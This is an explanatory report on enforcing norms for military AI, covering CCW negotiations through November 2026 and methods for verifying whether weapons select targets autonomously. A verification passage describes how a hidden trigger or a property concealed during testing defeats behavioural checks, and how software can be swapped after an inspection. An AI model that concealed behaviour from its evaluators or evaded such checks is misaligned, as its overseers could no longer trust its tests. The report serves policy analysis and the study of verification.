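# Enforcing Norms on Military AI: Verification, Built-in Limits and Responses to Violations

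## What does it mean to enforce a norm on military AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, plan operations, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and strike targets. Governments have responded with declarations on how militaries should use AI, most of them since 2019. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, compared 13 international initiatives on AI, seven of them specifically military. Much the same principles recur across them: obeying international law, keeping someone responsible and making sure people can intervene. The texts offer far less guidance on what should happen when a state agrees to these principles and then violates them.

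Enforcement addresses that gap. It covers everything besides goodwill that brings about compliance, from a lock in a weapon's software to sanctions against a government. It has moved up the diplomatic agenda. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations in 2025 to prepare for a summit on responsible military AI in February 2026. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's summary published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, says that success will increasingly depend on practical tools for carrying out principles that states have already stated.

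### Weapons, targeting software and human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars. It is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. Van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022) point out in *Shifting sands of strategic stability* that the Harpy can identify a radar but cannot determine whether civilians are around it.

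A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to people, who then decide. Israel used such systems, including the Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. A person remains in the process, at least formally, but Sweijs and Romansky note that it is unclear how far the software influenced or even determined the choice of targets.

Human control is the requirement that a responsible person understands, decides on and can stop an attack. Many governments endorse some version of it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examines what it means in practice by looking at weapons that armed forces already operate. The American Phalanx, a ship-mounted defence against incoming missiles, has had fully automatic tracking and targeting since the late 1970s. Specialists distinguish an operator "in the loop", whose approval the system needs, from one "on the loop", who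 supervises and may intervene. In air defence, either operator often has only a couple of seconds to act. Bode argues that decades of designing and using such systems have already shaped what states treat as enough control, mostly without public discussion. If so, "human control" is too vague to enforce as it stands. Two governments can both claim to respect it while one gives its operators minutes to decide and the other gives them too little time to use their veto.

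### One rule and one drone

Suppose a narrower norm requires a person to approve every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and a drone has two modes. In the first, an operator watches the video feed and authorises each strike. In the second, the drone searches an area, finds something that matches a stored target profile and attacks it without human approval. Both modes use the same airframe, camera and warhead, and differ only in a software setting.

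The drone is invented, but it closely resembles a real weapon, the Kargu-2 loitering munition, which the Turkish company STM once advertised as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2 in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. STM disputed this, saying that the operator performs the missions in full. Bode treats the episode as a sign of how uncertain outsiders are about how these weapons operate. A weapon with both modes could have been used either way, so examining the hardware alone cannot show which account is correct.

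### Norm, treaty obligation and internal policy

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, defines a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity" in *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020). By this definition, a norm doesn't have to be signed or even written down. Scholars disagree about when a norm counts as legal. Bode treats political declarations as soft, voluntary legal norms and contrasts them with social norms, which are often implicit. Sweijs and Romansky hold that a social norm becomes a legal one only when states codify it in law.

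The rule about the drone could exist in three forms, and a breach would mean something different in each.

A norm on military AI would resemble the Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023, which calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of military AI, among other measures. A state that ignores such a declaration damages its reputation and may lose influence, but it breaks no law.

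If the rule were a treaty obligation, it would bind the states that joined the treaty, and breaking it would be unlawful. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an existing treaty obligation, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

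If the rule were internal policy, it would be a government's instruction to its own forces, like the AI principles of the US Department of Defense. Commanders could discipline a subordinate who disregarded it, but other states would have no claim under it, and the government could change it.

Faesen and colleagues observe that treaties offer firmer assurance because states ratify them, but they take more resources to conclude and are harder to change. Political commitments are quicker to reach, cause fewer disputes over terms and can include companies. Some lawyers and diplomats would prefer no new norms because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers every weapon. They think new declarations only divert effort from applying it. Sweijs and Romansky accept that the existing law applies but agree with those who think states still have to spell out how. The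 drone example supports their view. The law requires the drone's owner to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it is much less clear on whether a person has to make that distinction, which is one of the questions states have argued about in Geneva.

### Adoptable, verifiable, enforceable

For a norm to change behaviour, Sweijs and Romansky argue, it should meet three conditions.

The norm should be *adoptable*, meaning that the states that matter can agree to it given their interests and values. They will consider the military advantage they would give up and who else is signing. A force that expects to lose radio contact with its drones has an obvious reason to keep the second mode, as does one that believes its enemy will keep it.

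A norm should be *verifiable*, meaning that others can establish whether a state complies. Verification may be formal, such as an inspection regime, or informal, such as monitoring by researchers and journalists. A norm can fail this test because nobody can observe the conduct in question, or because observation is technically possible but no institution exists to do it. States could fix the second problem. With AI, checkers can examine a system's technical characteristics or monitor its use in particular cases. Both are difficult with the drone. Its exterior doesn't show which mode it is in, and Sweijs and Romansky point out that a system can switch between AI and non-AI modes, or receive a software update after the inspectors have left.

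And it should be *enforceable*, so that someone can actually bring compliance about.

These conditions conflict. Sweijs and Romansky rate the principle that military AI must accord with international law as highly adoptable but weak on verification and enforcement, because there are no practical criteria for assessing it and no agreed red lines. They rate "governability", the principle that people must be able to take control of a system or switch it off, as less adoptable and easier to verify, but still hard to enforce. These ratings are two analysts' judgement, and other principles in their study do tolerably well on more than one condition. Still, the pattern is plausible. States readily sign vague principles because these commit them to little, so they may be less willing to sign something as specific as the approval rule for the drone.

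### Escalation beyond goodwill

The most useful idea in the 2024 paper is the link between verification and enforcement, although it gets only one sentence there. Sweijs and Romansky write that verification validates an "escalation" of enforcement beyond goodwill. In rough outline, a state makes a commitment and the others trust it to comply. If a check then finds that it has broken the rule, the others have grounds to condemn it publicly, hold it or its officials legally responsible, or demand reparation. If they take the same steps without a finding, they are acting on suspicion, and the accused state can say so.

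The paper cites Faesen and colleagues for this idea. They studied hybrid conflict rather than AI, meaning hostile acts such as election hacking that stay below the threshold of open war. They found norms attractive as a flexible tool but hard to enforce because they are voluntary. They then placed Western states' responses to five campaigns on a scale of coerciveness. Public attribution, indictments and diplomatic sanctions are at the mild end. Overt hacking operations and the planting of cyber tools in a rival's critical infrastructure are far up the scale.

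The responses on this scale also set precedents, and the harsher ones tended to set worse precedents. Planting tools in Russian infrastructure risked establishing a norm of mutual hostage-taking. Even the mild step of publishing detailed evidence raised the burden of proof. In the drone case, if accusers have to show their evidence, they need evidence about a software setting at a particular moment, and the drone's owner is best placed to have it.

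Some enforcement measures, however, such as refusing an export licence or building a lock into the software, work before anyone has broken a rule. Verification matters more for measures that respond to a breach than for those that try to make one impossible.

### The four stages

Enforcement can therefore start well before the battlefield. Sweijs and Romansky divide it into four stages, a scheme they take from van Hooft and colleagues. The 2022 study assessed how easily a state could produce ten military technologies, acquire them from others, field them and use them, and then looked for controls that fit each stage. Tim Sweijs co-authored all three HCSS studies, which helps explain the continuity between them.

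Governments can control *production* by restricting access to chips, training data, computing power and skilled people. They can also set standards for design and testing, and require a legal review before a weapon is finished. Van Hooft and colleagues rated only autonomous weapons that could upset the balance between nuclear powers. They judged these difficult to produce, which would make production a promising stage at which to intervene for them. But they add that simple autonomous weapons are relatively easy to build. The two-mode drone is one of these simple weapons.

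*Proliferation* is the spread of the weapon or its parts to others. To limit it, states control transfers. They keep lists of goods that need an export licence, and they can restrict who receives a chip and for what purpose. They could also try to slow the spread of expertise, for example through obligations in specialists' contracts. This approach suits physical goods better than software. Van Hooft and colleagues see most promise in controlling the machines that make advanced chips, because these machines are large and tangible and very few countries own them.

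*Deployment* means fielding a system with forces. A government decides which units receive the drone, after what tests and with what training, and whether the second mode comes enabled. Counting weapons, the classic method of nuclear arms control, works badly at this stage. According to van Hooft and colleagues, a weapon's autonomy depends more on how a force uses it than on its technical features. If a treaty allowed each side 500 autonomous drones, inspectors would have to count how many drones were set to operate autonomously.

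*Employment* is use in combat. At this stage only conduct is left to control, meaning the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the part a person plays in it. Orders and the law of armed conflict impose most of these controls. Engineers can add built-in limits, which are restrictions coded into the weapon so that it cannot act outside them, but they must do this long before the fighting starts.

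The stages are less separate in practice than in the scheme. When a company sends new software to a drone already at the front, production and employment happen in the same week, and the weapon may no longer match the one approved at the earlier stage.

Applied to the drone and the approval rule, each kind of enforcement needs the answer to a different question:

| Kind of enforcement | Question about the drone |
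|---|---|
| Inspection of the weapon | Does it have a mode that attacks without approval, and could an update add one later? |
| Investigation after an attack | Did a person approve this strike, and did that person know enough to decide? |
| Built-in limit | Can engineers make a strike impossible without an operator's signal, and can the owner undo their work? |
| Supplier's conditions | Can the company behind the software forbid the second mode, and would it learn of a breach? |
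| Export control | Which component is scarce enough that withholding it would stop the second mode? |
| A force's own review | Who inside the armed forces can refuse to field the drone or order the second mode disabled? |
| Response to a violation | Is the proof of an unapproved strike good enough to justify a penalty, and who would impose it? |

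## What enforcement do the present rules contain?

No international text on military AI gives anyone the right to inspect a weapon, demand the records of an attack or penalise a state for breaking its commitments. The texts that governments have agreed since 2019 largely restate the law of armed conflict, add some good practice and let each government judge its own conduct. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva ended with a mandate to draft a text on autonomous weapons whose legal status is still undecided, although it could have opened negotiations on a binding treaty.

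### Voluntary commitments

The oldest commitments come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Separate protocols attached to the treaty cover particular weapons. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles by consensus. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and states must review the legality of new weapons. Other principles cover hacking, the risk that terrorists obtain the weapons, and risk assessment during design. The principles do not require states to report, and they do not provide for checks or set consequences for a breach.

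The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 goes a little further. More than 50 states endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsers commit to legal reviews, auditable methods, training, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out these commitments. That comes close to a reporting duty, but each government decides what is appropriate, and nobody is responsible for checking that the information is accurate. An outsider could ask to see a legal review or a test record, which is more than the 2019 principles offer, but no endorser has to produce one. The declaration may also be losing US support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that another forum could absorb capacity-building work "previously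 done" under it.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost signatories as their texts have become more practical. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 states signed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States signed, but China abstained. In Spain in February 2026, governments considered a third text, Pathways to Action, which was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine among them.

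The text may not explain the whole drop. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. In any case, the summit texts provide for no inspections or penalties. The United States signed in Seoul but not in Spain, and no other signatory had any claim against it.

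The UN General Assembly can put nearly every government on record, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are only recommendations. In December 2024, 166 states voted for one such resolution and three voted against it: Belarus, North Korea and Russia. It led to a round of consultations in New York. A separate series of resolutions covers military AI more broadly. The United States supported the 2024 resolution in that series but opposed the next one, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The later resolution provided only for a three-day exchange of views in 2026 and a written summary, but the US delegation saw it as the start of a global governance regime.

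Only the United States and China took part in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima that November, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government defined human control or offered the other a way to check it. The statement also doesn't cover the software that informs the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had raised a false alarm would still comply. An early version of the Political Declaration had covered actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, but the United States removed that passage before the final version of November 2023.

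### Enforcement in the existing CCW protocols

A binding protocol would not necessarily bring much stronger enforcement. The CCW's parties have already adopted protocols on other weapons, and their compliance provisions are modest:

| Protocol | Records | Reports and meetings | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol IV on blinding lasers (1995) | None | None | No procedure; parties must train their forces in precautions |
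| Amended Protocol II on mines and booby-traps (1996) | Parties must record minefields and share the information after hostilities | Annual reports and an annual conference | Parties must prevent and suppress violations, punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol, and consult one another about problems |
| Protocol V on explosive remnants of war (2003) | Parties must record the munitions they use or abandon, as far as practicable | National reports and regular conferences | Parties must instruct and train their forces and consult one another about problems |

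None of these protocols lets one party inspect another or appoints a body to rule on an accusation. In 2006 the parties added compliance reports and a pool of experts for the whole convention, but not inspections. The mines protocol has the strongest enforcement provisions, but it leaves punishment to the violator's own government.

The recording duty in the mines protocol is the part most worth copying. Armed forces must record where they lay mines, mainly so that someone can clear them later, but the same record can show who mined a particular field. A similar record for an autonomous weapon would log the target profile, the search area, the hours of operation and the person who ordered the attack. The protocol also sets built-in limits by requiring certain mines to destroy or deactivate themselves.

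### The expert group's report of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to formulate "elements" of a possible instrument. It adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026, but they are not binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks. The elements characterise autonomous weapons, confirm that humanitarian law applies to them, require human judgement and control, and include measures to reduce risk and secure accountability.

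According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on the last day of the session that his understanding was that a system's characterisation depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or primary function. On this reading, the drone with two modes counts as an autonomous weapon whenever its owner uses it, even if an operator approves every strike. That would simplify one part of verification, because an inspector could show that the rules applied without proving which mode was on. In den Bosch also said that officers select the targets themselves when they pick out a particular enemy formation, but that the weapon selects them when it is sent to find any member of a class, such as tanks.

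Four limits on use recur in the group's work. Its 2023 report, which Digital Watch summarises, advised states to restrict the types of target where necessary, and also the duration, area and scale of an operation. The December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) again included limits on target types, duration and area, along with the number of engagements. The case for these limits is that an operator's knowledge goes out of date. An officer who sends the drone to a bridge with no civilians nearby can be confident that the area will stay clear of them for the next ten minutes, but hardly for the next ten hours. A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage if the officer is wrong. But neither text attached figures to the limits, so a government could claim to respect them with a ten-minute search or a ten-hour one.

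The December draft also limited autonomous weapons much more sharply, to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. States had dropped this limit by July 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to restore it. The ICRC argued that a tank remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers may be back in ordinary service when the weapon strikes. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but considered the July draft good enough to start negotiations.

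The group weakened that draft in the final week. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised version dated 3 September, one day before adoption, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group deleted the references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law.

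The loss of traceability is probably the most serious for enforcement. A traceable weapon leaves a record from which an investigator can reconstruct why it attacked, and the July draft would have required traceability. Predictability and reliability matter before a force fields the weapon, because testers can measure them. In den Bosch summarizes the remaining requirement as being that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapon in different circumstances. A future protocol could build on that, but people can understand a weapon in general without knowing what happened in a particular attack. Deleting the references to design and development also weakens the text at the production stage, when engineers would have to add the limits and the logs.

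The text kept legal review, in a paragraph that uses the word "must". Türkiye, where the Kargu-2's manufacturer is based, joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has. It has not joined the first Additional Protocol, so the duty in Article 36 to review new weapons does not bind it. On Türkiye's reading, the paragraph therefore adds nothing to its existing obligations. The United States has not joined that protocol either.

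On responsibility, the draft that states discussed in March referred to a "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the draft's statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The adopted report still has a part on responsibility and accountability. In den Bosch's summary mentions no international inspection, reports to other states or procedure for a government that suspects another of a breach. Judging by that summary, the report provides less enforcement than the mines protocol did in 1996.

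### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' wider count of states that supported or were open to a binding instrument had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

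The parties to the CCW take decisions by consensus, so in practice any one of them can stop a decision by objecting, even if a majority supports it. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia did so on the first day of the talks, when it blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers.

The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it shrank. Løvold plainly sides with the treaty's supporters, but the sequence of drafts is informative:

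- By Thursday evening the main parts were in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Later versions turned it into an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text still had states negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate".
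- By half past three both were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text. According to the legal news service JURIST, states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has finished.

The United States had argued for voluntary norms. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Britain was more cautious than its neighbours. In September 2025 France and Germany joined 40 other states in declaring the draft ready for negotiation, while Britain kept silent, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36. A year later Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support within the CCW and did not mention a treaty.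 Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, called the September report a solid foundation for further work.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" because the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots, which had asked for a treaty within one year, criticised the delay to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

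The consensus rule affects what a text contains as well as how long it takes to negotiate. A majority that needs the last objector's agreement will give up the wording that the objector dislikes most. A government that doesn't want outsiders examining its weapons will object to the provisions that make a norm verifiable, and the September deletions fit this pattern. A serious defence of the rule is that it keeps the leading military powers in the talks, since a treaty they refused to join would not bind them. But those powers have now also kept a veto over the legal form of whatever the expert group writes.

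The convention offers a way to convene negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8, under which a state can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority of the parties (currently 65) agrees, the Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would be enough if they were willing to go ahead against American and Russian opposition, which is far from certain. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus, so an objector could claim a veto there too. Governments have also concluded weapons treaties entirely outside consensus bodies.

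### Whether existing humanitarian law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that attacks cause. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose what forms that control takes. Part of this position is hard to dispute, since states must already prosecute war crimes whatever the weapon.

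Most governments at the Review Conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Those laws place obligations on states and people, and when software picks the target, it may be hard to establish who was at fault. Austria warned that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violating the law, partly because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

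On enforcement, the supporters of new rules have the better argument. Letting each state choose its own form of human control, as Russia wants, would leave "human control" as vague as it is now. Yet a protocol would improve enforcement only if its rules were definite and someone could check compliance. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is definite, because an inspector would know to look for a target profile that represents a person. But the ICRC's paper proposed no inspectors, and reading a target profile requires access to the weapon's software. Türkiye has already stated on the record that nothing in the September report obliges a state to share source code or training data.

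## Can inspectors tell whether a weapon selects its own targets?

Inspectors usually cannot tell by examining a weapon before it is used. The hardware of the two-mode drone doesn't show whether it can attack without approval, so the inspector would have to examine its software. Even if the owner lets the inspector read the code and it contains no such mode, the owner can install one the same evening. As Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Altmann supports a ban on autonomous weapons but considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack on its own.

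An inspector therefore has to get access to the code, understand it and make sure that it stays in place.

### Counting warheads from outside the canister

Inspectors have dealt with weapons that look alike before. The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It allowed the longer-range SS-25, which the Soviet Union wanted to station at former SS-20 bases. American negotiators worried that the sealed canister used to transport the SS-25 could hide an SS-20. But the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads, while the SS-25 carried only one.

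*Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes how inspectors used that difference. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each kind and measured the fast neutrons that the warheads emitted through their canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections the team measured only the outside of each canister. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

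This worked because the rule corresponded to a physical quantity that both sides could measure. The Soviet Union could in theory have swapped the missile after the inspectors left, but it would have needed a hidden SS-20 to put in the canister. By the end of May 1991 it had eliminated all the INF missiles it had declared, and the Americans could make 20 short-notice inspections a year. To swap the drone's software after an inspection, its owner needs only a copy of a file. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) also write, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI offers no equivalent.

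### Getting access to the code

Reading the code is the most direct of the four options that Lamberth and Scharre consider. It could reveal an autonomous attack mode, but it could also reveal weaknesses that an enemy would exploit, which is largely why states resist it.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes that inspectors examine only part of a weapon's software. Many experts had assumed that inspectors must see all of it, because any part they don't see might control the rest. A drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapon release. The owner could keep most of them closed as "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that AI runs inside them. The owner would open the weapon-release subsystem as a "verification zone", and inspectors would trace where its commands come from. The drone passes if an order to fire can come only from an open zone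 that a person controls. If the order can come from a closed zone, inspectors cannot rule out that AI gave it.

Engineers could separate the zones physically by leaving out the connection between them. Or they could send every command through a checkpoint, a program that accepts only certain commands from certain sources and is short enough for an inspector to read. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send the weapon coordinates but not a command to fire.

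This scheme's advantage is that the inspector doesn't have to understand the target-recognition software. But Mittelsteadt accepts that current weapons are not built for it. Their subsystems are often too interconnected to separate, the checkpoints might slow the weapons down, and opening even part of the software helps hackers. An order that reaches the drone by radio might also come from a program in the control station rather than a person, so the owner would have to open part of the station too. Even then, a checkpoint could at best show that a person sent the order, not that the person knew what the drone was aiming at.

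A cruder check is to look for AI chips, the specialised processors that run AI programs quickly. If the weapon-release subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. This reveals much less than reading code, and Mittelsteadt suggests it as a first pass. However, ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and he concedes they may be enough for a small drone. The check would also miss autonomous weapons that don't need AI, such as the Harpy, which dates from the 1980s.

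### Keeping the approved software in place

Mittelsteadt's main answer to software replacement is the hash code, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file completely changes the hash code, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. Inspectors would record the hash code of the approved software, then compute it again on the next visit and compare the two. A device on the drone could also do this between visits and transmit the result.

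Mittelsteadt considers whether a cheat could break the hash function and rightly finds it very improbable. It would be easier to deceive the device that reads the code, since the drone could run different code while storing an untouched copy of the approved code for the device to read. Inspectors would also have to include the drone's settings in the hash. If the approved program contains one mode in which a person selects targets and another in which the weapon does, switching between them doesn't change the program's hash. A rule that inspectors could check this way would have to ban the second mode even when it is off.

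Legitimate updates are a more ordinary problem. A hash code shows that software has changed but not how, so inspectors could not use it to tell a corrected map from a new attack mode. They would have to return after every update. Lamberth and Scharre describe a worse possibility, in which a force improves its software on the eve of a conflict, the monitoring device raises an alarm and other states conclude that the force has broken the agreement.

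Mittelsteadt suggests two other ways to detect changes:

- **Obfuscation** scrambles a program so that it still runs but people can't understand it. Inspectors could then keep a copy and compare it with the software they find later. According to the US defence research agency DARPA, whose estimate Mittelsteadt cites, an attacker could undo the best techniques of the time with about a day's work.
- **Van Eck monitoring** uses the electromagnetic radiation that electronics emit when they process code. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal patterns and report unfamiliar ones, without reading the code. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. But chips emit differently as they wear out, and power lines or radar jammers could also disturb the readings. The owner would have to accept a foreign sensor listening to emissions from which a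 skilled analyst can sometimes reconstruct code.

Lamberth and Scharre also suggest fixing the approved code in hardware, for example in memory that the drone can read but not overwrite. The owner would then have to replace a component to change the code, whether to cheat or to correct a mistake, which takes longer than uploading a file.

Later work has taken up parts of this programme without solving its central problem. Altmann uses hash codes for records made during attacks. Lamberth and Scharre call inspections a weak option unless states find a way to handle rapid software updates. They hope for methods that could prove how software behaves without disclosing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that such methods were still slow, citing a test in which verifying a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. A drone's software would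 be much smaller, but a proof about one run doesn't prevent the owner from running different software later.

Much of the newer research is about the development of very large AI models, where inspectors could look for data centres and chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does cover inspections of military factories, and describes them as feasible within two to four years, but says that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy are likely to be large obstacles. Those inspectors would look for particularly powerful new weapons, which are much easier to detect than a software mode in a small drone.

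### Understanding a neural network

Inspectors can read ordinary code, but target recognition often depends on a neural network. The network consists of many numbers adjusted during training, and an engineer cannot tell just by reading them what it will treat as a target. If the rule is that a person must approve each strike, inspectors can avoid this problem by tracing commands. Tracing doesn't help with the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because inspectors would need to know what the network recognises.

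An inspector could show the network thousands of images and record which ones it selects. The test might prove that the network recognises people, but not that it never does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. For example, a drone's owner could train a network to ignore people until it receives a particular signal.

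Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behavior from its internal workings, which is what an inspector would need to do here. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors applied to a language model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But the experimenters had access to the model's internals and a separate set of test examples, both of which outside inspectors generally lack.

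The explanations can also be unstable. Researchers often can't interpret a large model directly, so they train a simpler network to imitate part of it and then label the features that become active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this approach on five families of language models. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after, on a scale where 1 means the same features and 0 means none in common. In the least stable case, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 at the worst layer, and rewording the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05. In the most stable case, the corresponding figures were 0.70 and 0.38. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen appeared to be about workplace culture after it was reworded.

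Ladner and Althoff also produced the first formal guarantees of how closely such an imitation matches the original, and improved the match considerably with a new training method. But only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording, partly because the language model itself changed its prediction after 21 percent of the one-word substitutions.

A drone's target recogniser is smaller than a language model and has a narrower job, so it may be easier to explain. But inspectors would need evidence that the accused state's experts could not easily dismiss, and Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability cannot yet supply it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that explanations can mislead when researchers omit basic validity checks. *Pando* (2026) adds that it is often hard to show that interpretability tools find anything that questioning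 the model would not. Interpretability could already help a force examine its own weapons, because the force has full access to them and no reason to deceive itself. It is not ready for inspecting another force's weapons, and even a perfect explanation would cover only the network installed on the day of the visit.

### Regulating what outsiders can observe

Lamberth and Scharre's other three options avoid reading the software.

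States could regulate physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. If they fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, however they are controlled. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because it was harder to check which missiles carried nuclear warheads. Checking physical features would reveal few secrets to inspectors. The ban would cover the two-mode drone, but it would also cover every remotely controlled armed drone of that size, which would be a major loss for armed forces. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts, but he also thinks it is too late for one because around 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft.

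Rules on *observable behaviour* would not restrict a weapon's design. States might agree, for example, how an autonomous warship should act near other ships and how it should signal that it is about to use force. Other crews could see whether it complied without the owner revealing anything about its code. Such rules suit ships in peacetime better than drones in combat. A strike by the two-mode drone looks the same whether or not an operator approved it, unless the drone reacts faster than a person could. Outsiders would have even less to observe under a rule on AI in nuclear command. A software update can also change a weapon's behaviour overnight.

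The remaining option is to restrict *computing hardware*. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can control or try to track, and monitoring data centres might reveal a large training run. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Image recognition, which a drone needs, also takes much less computing power than it used to. Lamberth and Scharre cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given score on a standard image test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a roughly four-thousandfold fall. Chip controls might delay a state that wants the most advanced military AI, but they would hardly stop a small drone from recognising a truck, and they cannot show which mode the drone is in.

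### The Kargu-2 in Libya

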